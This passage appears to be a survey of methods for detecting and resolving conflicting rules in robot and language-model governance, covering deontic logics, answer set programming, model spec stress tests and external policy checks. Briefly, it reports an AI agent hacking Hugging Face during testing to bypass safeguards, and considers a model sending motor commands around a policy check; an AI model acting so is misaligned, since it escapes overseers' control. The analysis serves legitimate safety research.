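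Olson and colleagues prove that these rules never make the same act both permissible and not permissible in the same context. They also tested a dialogue agent called SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic conversations covering the different kinds of conflict. In one conversation, Plato likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the right reply is that SocialBot can't say. SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly.

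The perfect score is good evidence that the software follows the theory, but it is little evidence of how well the theory matches what people want, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and tested only one act, sharing preferences.

The guarantee is also narrower than it might seem. An obligation in this system only makes an act permissible and never gives the agent a reason to plan it. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this, describing norms as guard rails, not motivators. If R1 came after R2, the robot would be allowed to move for the fire crew, but nothing would make it do so. And the system follows one person's norms at a time. Both papers leave weighing several people's norms to future work, so neither explains what to do when a city and a manufacturer disagree.

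### The case for repairing the law

Wright opposes letting a machine settle legal conflicts by itself. She starts from Immanuel Kant's claim that duties cannot conflict, because two opposite actions cannot both be necessary. Actual laws do conflict, as her example of the stop sign at the military base shows. She therefore reads Kant's claim as a requirement that the duties a state enforces be consistent, even if its statutes conflict.

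Kant's reason is that even people who sincerely try to act well will disagree about their rights. Only a legitimate public authority can settle such disputes without one person imposing a private judgement on another. Wright argues that if the law leaves a duty undetermined, enforcing it wrongs somebody, and so does failing to enforce it.

Wright applies this to a case from Alchourrón. One statute requires the punishment of anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. In a cautious logic, we can conclude only that a minor has killed someone. Paraconsistent logics keep both duties and limit what follows from them. She thinks both responses miss the point of admitting the conflict, which is to get someone to resolve it. A court could exempt minors from the first statute, exempt killers from the second, or give one statute priority.

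Her implementation uses answer set programming, in which a program consists of rules and a solver computes every consistent set of conclusions that the rules support. These are the answer sets. Each legal rule applies unless it is "qualified", meaning that the case falls under an exception to it. A rule counts as qualified whenever its conclusion is absent from the answer set. For the robot after a crew's order, the encoding gives three answer sets:

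| R1, "move when ordered" | R2, "never move onto the road" | Resulting duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| applies | qualified | move |
| qualified | applies | stay off the road |
| qualified | qualified | none |

Wright then adds a constraint that every answer set must contain a ruling. This removes the last row, and somebody has to choose between the other two. If the city decides that the robot must move, a programmer adds an exception to R2, so that the robot must never move onto the road unless an emergency crew orders it to. The solver then finds one answer set, and anyone who reads the published rule will know what the robot will do.

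Her longer example is a killing in self-defence. A rule against murder forbids the shooting and a rule about self-defence permits it, which gives two answer sets. Criminal law settled this question long ago, so she writes self-defence into the murder rule as an exception, and only the permission remains. The murder rule keeps its general "unless qualified" clause, so a later case about insanity or necessity can produce a new conflict for someone to resolve.

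Repair is an attractive way to maintain a rule set. The solver lists the possible repairs, each with the exception it needs, and people with the right authority choose one. A four-valued record shows that R1 and R2 clash, but not how to rewrite them.

### When the repair comes too late

The fire crew can't wait for the city council to make a choice, but until somebody does, Wright's program has two answer sets. She says her logic requires selecting exactly one, but the encoding doesn't determine which. A controller that requested a single answer set from a solver would get whichever one the search reached first. By Kant's standard this is worse than private judgement, because the result depends on search order rather than on anyone's judgement.

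Her approach can meet this objection if the authority decides some cases provisionally. The city might order that emergency crews' instructions override manufacturers' manuals until it has revised the rules. The robot then has a lawful instruction to follow and can flag the case in its log for a proper repair. But the city's order is a ranking, made in advance for a class of conflicts that nobody has yet examined individually.

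In the meantime, the rest of the rules have to keep working. They work well in Wright's program because the duty to lock the compartment appears in both answer sets. Four-valued logic is therefore not the only way to reason safely around a conflict.

Wright's objection to paraconsistent logic also has less force against Belnap's reading of the values than against dialetheism. She objects to a state enforcing contradictory duties, but allows that the demand for consistency may not apply to logics of belief or knowledge. Under Belnap's reading, the robot's memory only describes what the documents contain and leaves open what anyone may enforce. A designer can keep that description and still insist, as Wright does, that someone repair the rules.

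### Recording the conflict as data

Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, build a record of this kind with classical tools. The Semantic Web is a set of standards for publishing data that machines can combine. Its basic format, RDF, stores information as three-part statements such as "John – parks in – this street". Their system adds a statement that connects two others with "is in conflict with".

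Robaldo and Pozzato distinguish conflicts from contradictions. In their definition, two deontic statements conflict if complying with one, or making use of it if it is a permission, means violating the other. For example, if there is a fire inside a building and a sandstorm outside, one rule may oblige people to leave and another may oblige them to stay. Both obligations can logically hold at once, although people will have to break one of them. A contradiction, such as an animal being both a dog and a cat, is logically impossible.

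Their definition also counts the cycle path case as a conflict, because a robot that uses R6's permission breaks R7. A duty to pay £3 does not conflict with a ban on paying in cash, because one can pay by card, but a duty to pay £3 in cash would. This agrees with the 2024 calculus's result about cooking and vegetables.

Facts can also make compliance impossible. In one of Robaldo and Pozzato's examples, drivers must pay at a parking meter in Sketty, Swansea, that only accepts cash. If the government then bans cash payments, a driver who parks there has to break one of the two rules. They want software to report such cases, since it would be unfair to punish drivers for something they could not avoid. None of the robot's seven rules is about a physical obstacle, but a real robot would meet many, such as a kerb too high for its wheels.

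Most paraconsistent logicians avoid explosion by giving up disjunctive syllogism, but Robaldo and Pozzato give up the step from "A" to "A or B" instead. They do this because a program that could join any statement to a known one with "or" would keep adding data until it ran out of memory. Because their system keeps disjunctive syllogism, it can infer that Smith ought to do national service and that the robot ought to give way at a garage exit.

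The system also needs a separate rule for the Smith argument, and it includes one. But it lacks a general principle of inheritance, by which a duty implies whatever follows from it. Robaldo and Pozzato didn't need that principle for their examples, but a rule set that relies on many inferences of this kind would need extra rules.

The system also uses one label for every kind of conflict, so someone who wants to separate R1 and R2, which force a breach, from R6 and R7, which do not, has to look at the original statements. Another limitation is that it finds conflicts only between duties of particular individuals. It reports no conflict between "everyone must leave" and "everyone must stay" until the data include a person in the building. To check the robot's rules in the workshop, an engineer would have to invent a robot and a fire crew, run the rules on them, and repeat this for every combination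 of circumstances. PBel's solver is better suited to this because it searches all possible requests at once.

### Conflicts that no ranking settles

Robaldo and Pozzato leave priorities out because they are interested in conflicts where neither rule is stronger. Such conflicts are easy to find even in a carefully ranked rule set.

Two rules may have equal rank. Wright's traffic laws could come from the same legislature on the same day, and one is specific to a kind of sign while the other is specific to a kind of place.

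A single rule can also conflict with itself. Suppose the city required robots to obey every emergency crew, and two crews gave opposite orders. Ranking that rule above the manual would not help, because the rule requires robots to obey both orders. The city would have to add another rule, such as one giving priority to the crew in charge of the scene.

Sometimes the parties cannot agree on a ranking, or the usual maxims produce different rankings. Preferring the more specific rule or the higher authority puts R1 above R2, but preferring the later rule puts R2 first if the manual is newer. Someone then has to rank the maxims. Priorities can also form a circle, in which the manual overrides the city code, the privacy annex overrides the manual, and the city code overrides the annex. Piazza and Sabatini discuss three default rules with this structure and get three consistent sets of conclusions,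 one for each rule, with no basis for choosing among them.

The methods report an unsettled conflict in different ways. In the table, nobody has ranked R1 and R2, and a crew has given its order.

| Method | Moving onto the road | Sounding the horn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defeasible deontic logic | no duty either way | no duty either way |
| Constrained input/output logic, cautious | no duty either way | no duty either way |
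| Olson and colleagues | the later rule decides | the designer's default decides |
| Wright | two answer sets with opposite duties | no duty in either answer set |
| Robaldo and Pozzato | two duties, recorded as conflicting | no record |
| Four-valued obligation logic | required and forbidden | neither |

A controller that receives only the conclusions of the first two methods can't distinguish the road question, which needs a decision, from the horn question, which may not. Olson and colleagues' system always gives an answer, but the answer does not show that two rules clashed. The last three methods all show the clash, two of them without a four-valued logic.

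## Can four-valued logic help govern agents built on language models?

The logics and policy languages described so far need rules already translated into symbols, but agents built on large language models get most of their rules in ordinary prose. The company that trains such a model also writes a long document about how the model should behave and uses it in training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The rules in such a document can conflict with each other, even though they all come from one company.

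### Searching a rule book for conflicts

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such conflicts on a large scale. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers added versions in which the user leans towards one of the two values, which brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

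Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores, for whichever value divided the models more. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000.

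Models from different companies may disagree simply because their rules differ, so it is more useful to compare five OpenAI models trained to follow the same Model Spec. Three judge models read the whole Model Spec and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. The table counts an answer as flagged if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of the five answers flagged | All five flagged |
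| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could have kept them. This is a sensible way to find suspicious cases, but it doesn't prove a contradiction, because five models can also make five different mistakes. The judges were also unreliable, with any two agreeing on only 68 to 77 percent of answers. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the rules conflict in ordinary use.

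The individual cases are better evidence. The Model Spec told models to "assume best intentions" and also restricted dangerous information. When a request was risky but might have come from a legitimate researcher, answering broke the safety rules and refusing broke the rule about intentions. This is an obligation conflict, like the one between R1 and R2. In another case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing followed the principles about factual accuracy but broke one about presenting views from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

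Zhang and colleagues also found something close to a normative gap. When a user in a dangerous neighbourhood asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused, but only some also suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed both kinds of answer because the Model Spec contained no guidance on which was better.

Other problems did not involve conflicting rules. One parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote it. One judge found nothing false in it, but another thought the omission violated the factual accuracy requirement. Recording "both" would be misleading unless the record also showed that the judges disagreed about a single rule. A clearer definition of accuracy would help, but ranking the rules would not, because only one rule was in dispute.

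### How the companies handle conflicts

OpenAI resolves conflicts between policies and instructions mainly by ranking them. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its goals can conflict and told models to follow a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a chain made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the one with the higher level prevails. For example, a safety rule outranks a user's request for help making a bomb. But if a user asks the model to mock them, OpenAI wants the request to prevail over a lower-ranking policy against abuse.

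This ranking applies to individual instructions. Under a clause that OpenAI quotes in describing a Model Spec test set, a model must try to follow every applicable instruction except those that conflict with a higher-ranked one. If one of a user's instructions is overridden, the model must therefore still try to follow the others. In Glavaničová and Pascucci's system, by contrast, a higher-ranked source cancels everything in the lower one.

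OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it has five central values: fidelity to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, and care. The revision updated the chain of command, although *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can override the weakest defaults. When an instruction is ambiguous, the model should cover the likely meanings if it can and ask for clarification if necessary.

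Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. Character is harder to express in deontic logic than rules are, because the operator O applies to acts. A rule such as "lock the compartment" already specifies the act, but somebody has to decide which acts a virtue such as kindness requires before O can be applied.

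Authority levels also can't settle a conflict between instructions of equal rank. Suppose the delivery robot's controller is a language model, and its developer pastes the city code, the manual and the privacy annex into one message. All seven rules then come from the developer. Unless a higher-ranked rule resolves the conflict, the chain of command doesn't determine whether R1 takes priority over R2.

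### Asking a model to verify and to refute

A program that looks for such conflicts must translate prose into logical values. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, an extended version of a 2025 paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) propose using a language model for this step. Their system is a modern form of Belnap's computer in which a language model supplies the reports.

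For each simple statement, the program asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The two answers serve as the told-true and told-false marks. The table gives results for the three larger models in the study on claims from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half of the proposed answers were correct.

| Can it verify the claim? | Can it refute the claim? | Value | Share of claims |
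| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | true | 22.8% |
| no | yes | false | 35.7% |
| yes | yes | both | 31.0% |
| no | no | neither | 10.6% |

One example in the paper is the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492. The model can neither verify nor refute this claim, because people disagree about who discovered America. A single question with the options "true" and "false" would have forced the model to choose one of them.

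A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, but a proof needs each statement to keep its value. The program therefore asks each question several times and stores the majority answer for the rest of the proof. The reasoner treats the stored answers like any other assignment of values, which is how Allen and colleagues prove that adding a language model leaves the logic sound and complete. This means the reasoner can prove every conclusion that follows in the logic and no others, although the model's answers may still be wrong.

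### Why nine values

The program has a third outcome for each question, used when the model returns no usable answer because the connection times out or the model does not follow the instructions. Two questions with three outcomes each give nine values.

With only four values, the program would have to record a failed request as "cannot verify" or "cannot refute". A network failure could then make a prohibition look like a normative gap, and a robot that treats every unregulated act as allowed might perform the prohibited act. In the tests on factual questions, none of the 14,400 calls failed. Allen and colleagues keep a separate outcome for failed requests for use with smaller models and busier systems.

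Its reasoner also uses a different logic, Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, in which a compound statement has a missing answer whenever one of its parts does. Suppose the model verifies A, but the request about B times out. The verification mark of "A or B" is then missing too, so "A or B" does not follow from A. Disjunctive syllogism also fails, for the same reason as in FDE. The logic therefore blocks both steps of the argument that the delivery robot is under water, while FDE blocks only the second.

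### What the tests found

Allen and colleagues tested the two-question method on 400 claims from SimpleQA and 400 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six language models and three styles of prompt, and compared the results with those from a single true-or-false question. They measured performance by macro-F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines how often a judge's verdicts are right with how many of the true and false claims it identifies.

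Asking two questions raised macro-F1 by 0.062 on average, but coverage fell by 46 percentage points because the method gives no verdict when the value is "both" or "neither". The macro-F1 score includes only claims that received a verdict, while the single-question judge had to rule on every claim, so at least part of the gain may come from skipping hard claims. Allen and colleagues regard withholding a verdict as an advantage where a mistake does more harm than a missing answer, as in medical diagnosis. A fairer test of the two questions would let the single-question judge skip as many claims.

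The values also depended heavily on which model judged the claims. On SimpleQA, with one style of prompt, the GPT models answered "both" for 59 percent of claims and "neither" for almost none, while the Claude models answered "both" for about 20 percent and "neither" for about 30 percent. Because the claims were the same, a "both" from this method may reflect the model more than the subject of the claim.

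For a longer demonstration, Allen and colleagues built a knowledge base about medicines. It contained 228 statements, made up of 28 general rules and 200 facts about particular drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The procedure had three steps:

1. The reasoner applied the rules to the facts and derived 712 further statements, including "Valium is not addictive".
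2. GPT-4o tried to verify and to refute each derived statement. It refuted the one about Valium.
3. The reasoner kept both results, so the statement was told true by the knowledge base and told false by the model.

The system found 92 statements that were both true and false in this sense. They included the claims that each of 25 opioids is non-addictive and that each of 11 beta-blockers is safe for people with asthma. The contradictions did not spread to the rest of the knowledge base. GPT-4o also confirmed conclusions from accurate rules, for example that Valium is a sedative.

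This is a useful way to find mistakes that nothing else in the knowledge base contradicts, such as the claim about Valium. However, it depends on the model being right where the rules are wrong, and it would have found no conflict if the model had made the same mistake. The demonstration is also weak evidence for paraconsistent reasoning in particular, because a simple engine that applies rules step by step would not have derived every possible statement from the contradiction either. Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoning to future work.

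### From facts about drugs to duties

None of these tests involved obligations. A model's training data includes a great deal about whether Valium is addictive, but it may not include the three documents that determine whether a robot must record video. Allen and colleagues explain that a model can neither verify nor refute claims about an unknown name such as "compound7". They suggest finding relevant documents and including them in the prompt, which would be essential for private rule sets.

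The same procedure could be applied to statements of the form "the rules oblige the agent to do x". This is an untested extension of the method:

1. Ask the model for a passage that imposes the duty, and separately for a passage that denies it. Tell the model that the absence of a rule is not a denial.
2. Have ordinary software confirm that the quoted passages really appear in the documents.
3. Repeat both questions for "the rules oblige the agent not to do x".
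4. Store the marks along with the passages behind them.

For the delivery robot, after a fire crew's order, a careful reader would give these answers:

| Statement | Passage that imposes the duty | Passage that denies it | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot must record video | R4 | R5 | both |
| The robot must move onto the road | R1 | none | true |
| The robot must not move onto the road | R2 | none | true |
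| The robot must sound its horn | none | none | neither |

In the second row, a language model could easily mistakenly cite R2, which forbids moving, as a denial of the duty to move. The obligation conflict would then look like a direct contradiction. A program should therefore identify an obligation conflict by checking whether a duty to act and a duty not to act are both marked told-true.

Models are likely to make more errors here than with medicines, because deciding what a document requires is closer to the judges' task in Zhang and colleagues' study than to recalling whether opioids are addictive. Those judges were given the whole Model Spec and still disagreed on roughly a quarter to a third of answers. A test could use rule sets in which lawyers have already marked the conflicts, then count how many conflicts each model misses and how many it wrongly reports. It should include several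 models, because the GPT and Claude models used "both" so differently.

### Stopping at the first contradiction

A system can also respond to a contradiction by ceasing to reason. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) train language models to do this. Each test problem has facts, rules and yes-or-no questions. They insert a fact that contradicts the others into one version of each problem. The model should then detect the inconsistency, stop and answer "false" to every question.

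Three smaller models that had solved all the original problems solved none of the contradictory ones, though one wrong answer was enough to fail a whole problem. GPT-4o, scored question by question, gave the required answer 56 percent of the time. It often pointed out an inconsistency and then ignored it. For example, given "A implies B", "A" and "not B", it would note the contradiction and still conclude B.

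Drawing that conclusion is a mistake only under the rule that reasoning must stop. In FDE with the conditional that keeps modus ponens, both B and "not B" follow from these premises, so GPT-4o's error in this logic was to report only one of them.

Bao and colleagues train models to check the premises before drawing conclusions. After this training, two models solved every contradictory problem, although the problems came from the same template as the training data. Checking first is useful however a system then handles a contradiction, and a four-valued reasoner also needs a way to detect that a statement has been marked both true and false.

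Stopping would work badly for the delivery robot, though it makes sense when one bad premise casts doubt on everything else. R4 and R5 contradict each other, so the answer to every question would be "false", including whether the compartment must stay locked. Every duty would therefore fail, whereas under explosion every duty would hold. Bao and colleagues chose "false" so that they could score the answers as right or wrong. A controller would at least need a separate answer meaning "reasoning stopped". Otherwise, it might treat the lost duty as permission to unlock the compartment.

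### A check outside the model

Choosing a logic for the rules does not determine how a language model will behave. GPT-4o, for example, tends to note a contradiction and continue reasoning despite it. A four-valued reasoner follows FDE because its code calculates the marks that way, whereas a language model generates text from patterns it learned in training. Putting the truth tables in the prompt or rewarding the model for following them may make the right inferences more common, but does not guarantee them.

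CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI said, after the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document. Removing every contradiction from the Model Spec would make the training target clearer but would not guarantee that a model meets it.

A logic can govern a separate program that checks each action before it happens, as policy engines do. Suppose the robot's language model proposes to use the cycle path. The program receives the request and refers any conflict between rules to the operator. Only this program is connected to the motors, so the robot stays off the path unless the operator approves.

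The check calculates the same result from the same rules and facts, whether the language model detected the conflict, misread R7 or produced a persuasive argument for going ahead. If people have written and reviewed the stored rules, the decision requires no language model.

If a language model supplies the marks, some of its unreliability returns. Even when the logic is applied correctly, wrong marks can lead to wrong conclusions. It is safer to have the model read the documents in advance and have people confirm the marks before the robot uses them. Reports about the street, such as whether a fire crew has given an order, still have to arrive while the robot is working, and they can also be wrong.

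The policy check also controls only the actions that pass through it. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents hacked the company Hugging Face during testing, which CNA cites as an example of how advanced models can bypass safeguards while pursuing a goal. If the robot's language model could send commands to the motors by another route, the values in the policy check would not affect where the robot went.

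## What does tolerating contradictions cost in checking, computing and accountability?

A program that checks a robot's actions is only as good as its rules, so engineers test the rules first. The most basic test is whether all the rules can hold at once. In classical logic, contradictory rules fail this test, and someone then looks for the mistake. In FDE, the basic four-valued logic, every set of rules passes, even a contradictory one.

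### Why every rule set passes

A set of formulas has a model in FDE if some valuation gives every formula in the set the told-true mark. One valuation does this for all sets:

1. Give every simple statement the value both.
2. Negation swaps the two marks, so if A has both marks, ¬A has both too.
3. If A and B each have both marks, so do A ∧ B and A ∨ B.
4. Every formula comes from simple statements by finitely many of these steps, so every formula has the value both and therefore the told-true mark.

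The obligation operator doesn't change this. If there is one ideal world and every simple statement is marked both true and false there, every duty is marked both true and false too. The conditional that keeps modus ponens doesn't change it either, because "if A then B" is marked both true and false whenever A and B are.

The test can fail only if the language contains something stronger, such as the consistency operator ∘ or a constant whose value is always false. Coste-Marquis and Marquis point out in *Complexity Results for Paraconsistent Inference Relations* that everything follows from such a constant, even in these logics. Middelburg uses one to express the consistency of A in an enriched Logic of Paradox as "if A then false, or if not A then false". In four-valued logic, this formula also holds when A has the value neither, so it rules out contradictions but allows gaps.

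### What a classical checker finds

A consistency test can expose a badly written rule even when the intended rules are fine. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, translate rules from standard deontic logic (SDL) into a form that a theorem prover called Hyper can read. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about a thief:

- She ought not to steal.
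- She steals.
- If she steals, she ought to be punished.
- If she does not steal, she ought not to be punished.

One formal version of these sentences is inconsistent, although the sentences themselves seem compatible. It applies O to the whole last sentence, so that it reads "it ought to be the case that if she does not steal, she is not punished". Together with the first sentence, this implies that she ought not to be punished, while the second and third imply that she ought to be. SDL does not allow both duties, so Hyper reports an inconsistency. Applying O only to "she is not punished" removes the problem.

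The four-valued logic accepts the faulty version. If its conditional keeps modus ponens, "she is punished" is both true and false in every ideal world.

Furbach and colleagues also use inconsistency to prove guarantees. In their hospital example, one robot can end a patient's life support and another can delay pain medication. To test whether an ethical code guarantees the best outcome, they assume that the rules permit some other outcome and look for an inconsistency. Of the four codes they consider, only the one that forbids both acts guarantees the best outcome. This method cannot prove anything in FDE, where no set of formulas is inconsistent.

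Classical checkers can handle realistic rule sets. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tested a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots and a self-driving car that gives priority to emergency vehicles. Teams of engineers, lawyers, ethicists and others had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool still found 20 conflicts, 4 of them among the car's 19 rules, taking less than a minute per system. The rule writers were co-authors of the paper but worked separately from the tool's builders.

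All 20 were situational conflicts, which *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) defines as conflicts that arise in at least one situation that triggers the rule. A rule has a vacuous conflict if every situation that triggers it leads to a breach. By this definition, R1 has a vacuous conflict because every emergency order to move onto the road clashes with R2. Checking the situations that trigger R1 finds this conflict before deployment, as PBel's solver does.

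*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a user has fallen and refuses help, the robot must wait several minutes before calling. The two rules clash if the alarm sounds during that wait. Shortening the wait to one minute resolves the conflict.

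The ban also prevents the robot from ever calling for help for an unconscious person, who cannot agree to the call. This second defect is not a contradiction. The checker finds it by testing whether the rules leave any way to make the call. In FDE, the same test would always return yes, so it would miss the defect.

### Listing and counting the contradictions

An engineer using FDE can ask which statements must have the value "both", instead of whether the rules are consistent. A statement must have this value if it and its negation each follow from the rules.

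Before any order, the delivery robot's list of simple duties includes only Ov, which follows from R4 and R5, and O¬c, which follows from R6 and R7 if "permitted" means "not forbidden". If the engineer then assumes that a crew has given an order and uses the conditional that keeps modus ponens, the list also includes Om and O¬m.

The four-valued list can reveal new errors that a yes-or-no test misses when the rules are already inconsistent. R4 and R5 make the robot's rules inconsistent from the start, so a classical test fails. If a technician then loads a second copy of R3 with "unlocked" typed for "locked", the test still fails as before, but the four-valued list gains two entries, Ol and O¬l.

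Better classical tools also identify the conflicting rules. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), LEGOS-SLEEC analyses a system that monitors patients outdoors. It identifies one rule that stops tracking when a patient's consent changes and another that requires tracking to continue once started.

A list of simple duties can miss a conflict. Suppose the rules for garage exits require the robot to stop or give way, but forbid it to stop and forbid it to give way. In every ideal world, either "the robot stops" or "the robot gives way" must then have the value "both" (true and false), but the rules don't determine which. The list includes neither a duty to stop nor a duty to give way, because each is plainly false in some models.

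The program finds this conflict by counting. It looks for the model in which the fewest simple statements have the value "both" and reports that number. Here the number is one, whereas rules that are consistent in SDL give zero. An engineer can run the count before and after loading each document and investigate any increase. But someone has to decide how many contradictions are acceptable, which a pass-or-fail test does not require.

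### How much computing it takes

Propositional FDE, which has no obligation operator, is no harder to compute than classical logic. In both, deciding whether a conclusion follows from some premises is coNP-complete in general (Coste-Marquis and Marquis). A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

FDE is easier than classical logic when the premises use only ¬, ∧ and ∨ and the conclusion is a simple statement. The problem is then in P, meaning that the time needed grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the input. A single trial is enough, by a method that Coste-Marquis and Marquis credit to Cadoli and Schaerf:

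1. Give the conclusion only the told-false mark, and give every other simple statement both marks.
2. If all the premises have the told-true mark, this valuation is a counterexample, and the conclusion does not follow.
3. If some premise lacks that mark, the conclusion follows. Any other possible counterexample has the same marks or fewer, and removing marks can never give a premise the told-true mark.

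The problem also remains in P for longer conclusions if both the premises and the conclusion are in conjunctive normal form, meaning that they consist of clauses joined by "and", with each clause using "or" to join simple statements or their negations. However, this speed comes from the same weakness that invalidates the Smith argument, since ruling out one alternative in FDE doesn't establish the other. Adding a falsity constant and the conditional that keeps modus ponens makes the problem coNP-complete again, even for a simple conclusion.

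Recovering the lost conclusions takes more computation. Some refined logics consider only the least contradictory models, meaning those for which no other model's contradictory statements are a proper subset of their own. To show that a conclusion doesn't follow, a program has to find a model in which it fails and show that this model is among the least contradictory. Coste-Marquis and Marquis prove that deciding whether a conclusion follows is Πᵖ₂-complete, one level above coNP in the polynomial hierarchy.

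| Logic | General case | Premises in conjunctive normal form, simple conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| FDE | coNP-complete | in P |
| Four-valued logic with as few contradictions as possible | Πᵖ₂-complete | Πᵖ₂-complete |

Adaptive logics, which assume consistency until the premises force a contradiction, can be even harder to compute with if the set of premises is infinite. *The undecidability of propositional adaptive logic* (Horsten and Welch, 2007) shows that no program can decide in general what follows from the premises, even if a program can recognise every premise. It places the problem as high as Σ⁰₃, well beyond deciding whether a program will ever stop. *Adaptive logics using the minimal abnormality strategy are Pi11 -complex* (Verdée, 2009) corrects this result for one strategy, minimal abnormality, which can reach the much higher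 level Π¹₁.

These results are less serious for robots because a robot has finitely many rules, and in propositional logic a program can in principle check every valuation. Batens's *On a Partial Decision Method for Dynamic Proofs* gives an algorithm that decides whether a conclusion is finally derived in one propositional adaptive logic. But if the rules need first-order logic, which can express general claims about all robots and all crews, this question can be undecidable even for a finite set of premises, according to Horsten and Welch.

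Batens, Verdée and colleagues (2009), in *Yes fellows, most human reasoning is complex*, reply that adaptive logics are worth having despite their complexity because they explain forms of reasoning that people often use. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of reasoning, but a controller still needs its answer in time to act on it.

### Using an ordinary solver

Engineers can use a classical theorem prover for FDE. Arieli's *Paraconsistent Reasoning and Preferential Entailments by Signed Quantified Boolean Formulae* translates FDE into classical logic by replacing each simple statement p with two classical ones, p⁺ for "p has the told-true mark" and p⁻ for "p has the told-false mark". After De Morgan's laws have moved every negation inward, p becomes p⁺, ¬p becomes p⁻, and "and" and "or" stay as they are. A conclusion follows in FDE exactly when its translation follows classically from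 the translated premises, and the translation takes polynomial time.

For R4 and R5, we can treat Ov as a simple statement:

1. R4, which is Ov, becomes Ov⁺.
2. R5, which is ¬Ov, becomes Ov⁻. In classical logic this is a separate statement, so it does not contradict Ov⁺.
3. To ask whether the robot is under water, add ¬w⁺ and ask the solver for a valuation. It makes Ov⁺ and Ov⁻ true and w⁺ false, so w does not follow.
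4. To ask whether Ov must have the value both, remove ¬w⁺ and add ¬(Ov⁺ ∧ Ov⁻). No valuation satisfies all three formulas, so the answer is yes.

Proof by refutation therefore works again, as long as the program applies it to the translated formulas. An engineer can also restore a consistency test that can fail. For example, adding ¬(Ol⁺ ∧ Ol⁻) makes the test fail if the rules both assert and deny the duty to lock the compartment.

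R1 translates to e⁻ ∨ Om⁺ if it is read as the material conditional ¬e ∨ Om, and to ¬e⁺ ∨ Om⁺ if it is read as the conditional that keeps modus ponens.

Treating duties as simple statements hides the step from O¬m to ¬Om, which depends on what happens in the ideal worlds. To include that step, the program needs a separate m⁺ and m⁻ for each ideal world. An ordinary solver is also not enough to find models with as few contradictions as possible. Arieli expresses this condition with quantified Boolean formulas, which can quantify over all valuations and have their own solvers.

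### Did the robot comply?

If the robot finishes a delivery without recording video, whether it complied with its rules depends on what "complied" means, because it has a duty to record under R4 and no such duty under R5.

| Meaning of "the robot complied" | No video | Video recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It fulfilled every duty that any rule asserts | no | yes |
| It fulfilled every duty that some rule asserts and no rule denies | yes | yes |
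| It fulfilled the duties in a named source | city code: no; privacy annex: yes | yes for both |
| "It has no duty to record, or it records" is true in FDE | both | true |

The last row follows from the truth tables. Ov has the value *both*, so ¬Ov does too. If v ("the robot records video") is false, then ¬Ov ∨ v ("the robot has no duty to record, or it records") has the value *both*. Its negation, "the robot has a duty to record and does not record", also has the value *both*. An operator could then announce that a formal check had confirmed compliance, and a critic could cite the same check as confirming a breach.

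The second reading is the most open to abuse, because anyone who can add a document can cancel a duty by denying it. Oddly, in the road case, it also means that a robot that blocks a fire engine would have complied. This is because R2 implies, in the four-valued obligation logic, that the robot has no duty to move, so the duty in R1 counts as disputed. The robot would not have complied if the program counted only denials that appear in the documents.

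The third reading is the safest for a compliance report, because it shows which document the robot followed and which it breached. It does not settle whether anyone should be penalised. On Wright's view, enforceable duties must be consistent, so an authority would have to resolve the clash between R4 and R5 before penalising anyone.

### What the log should contain

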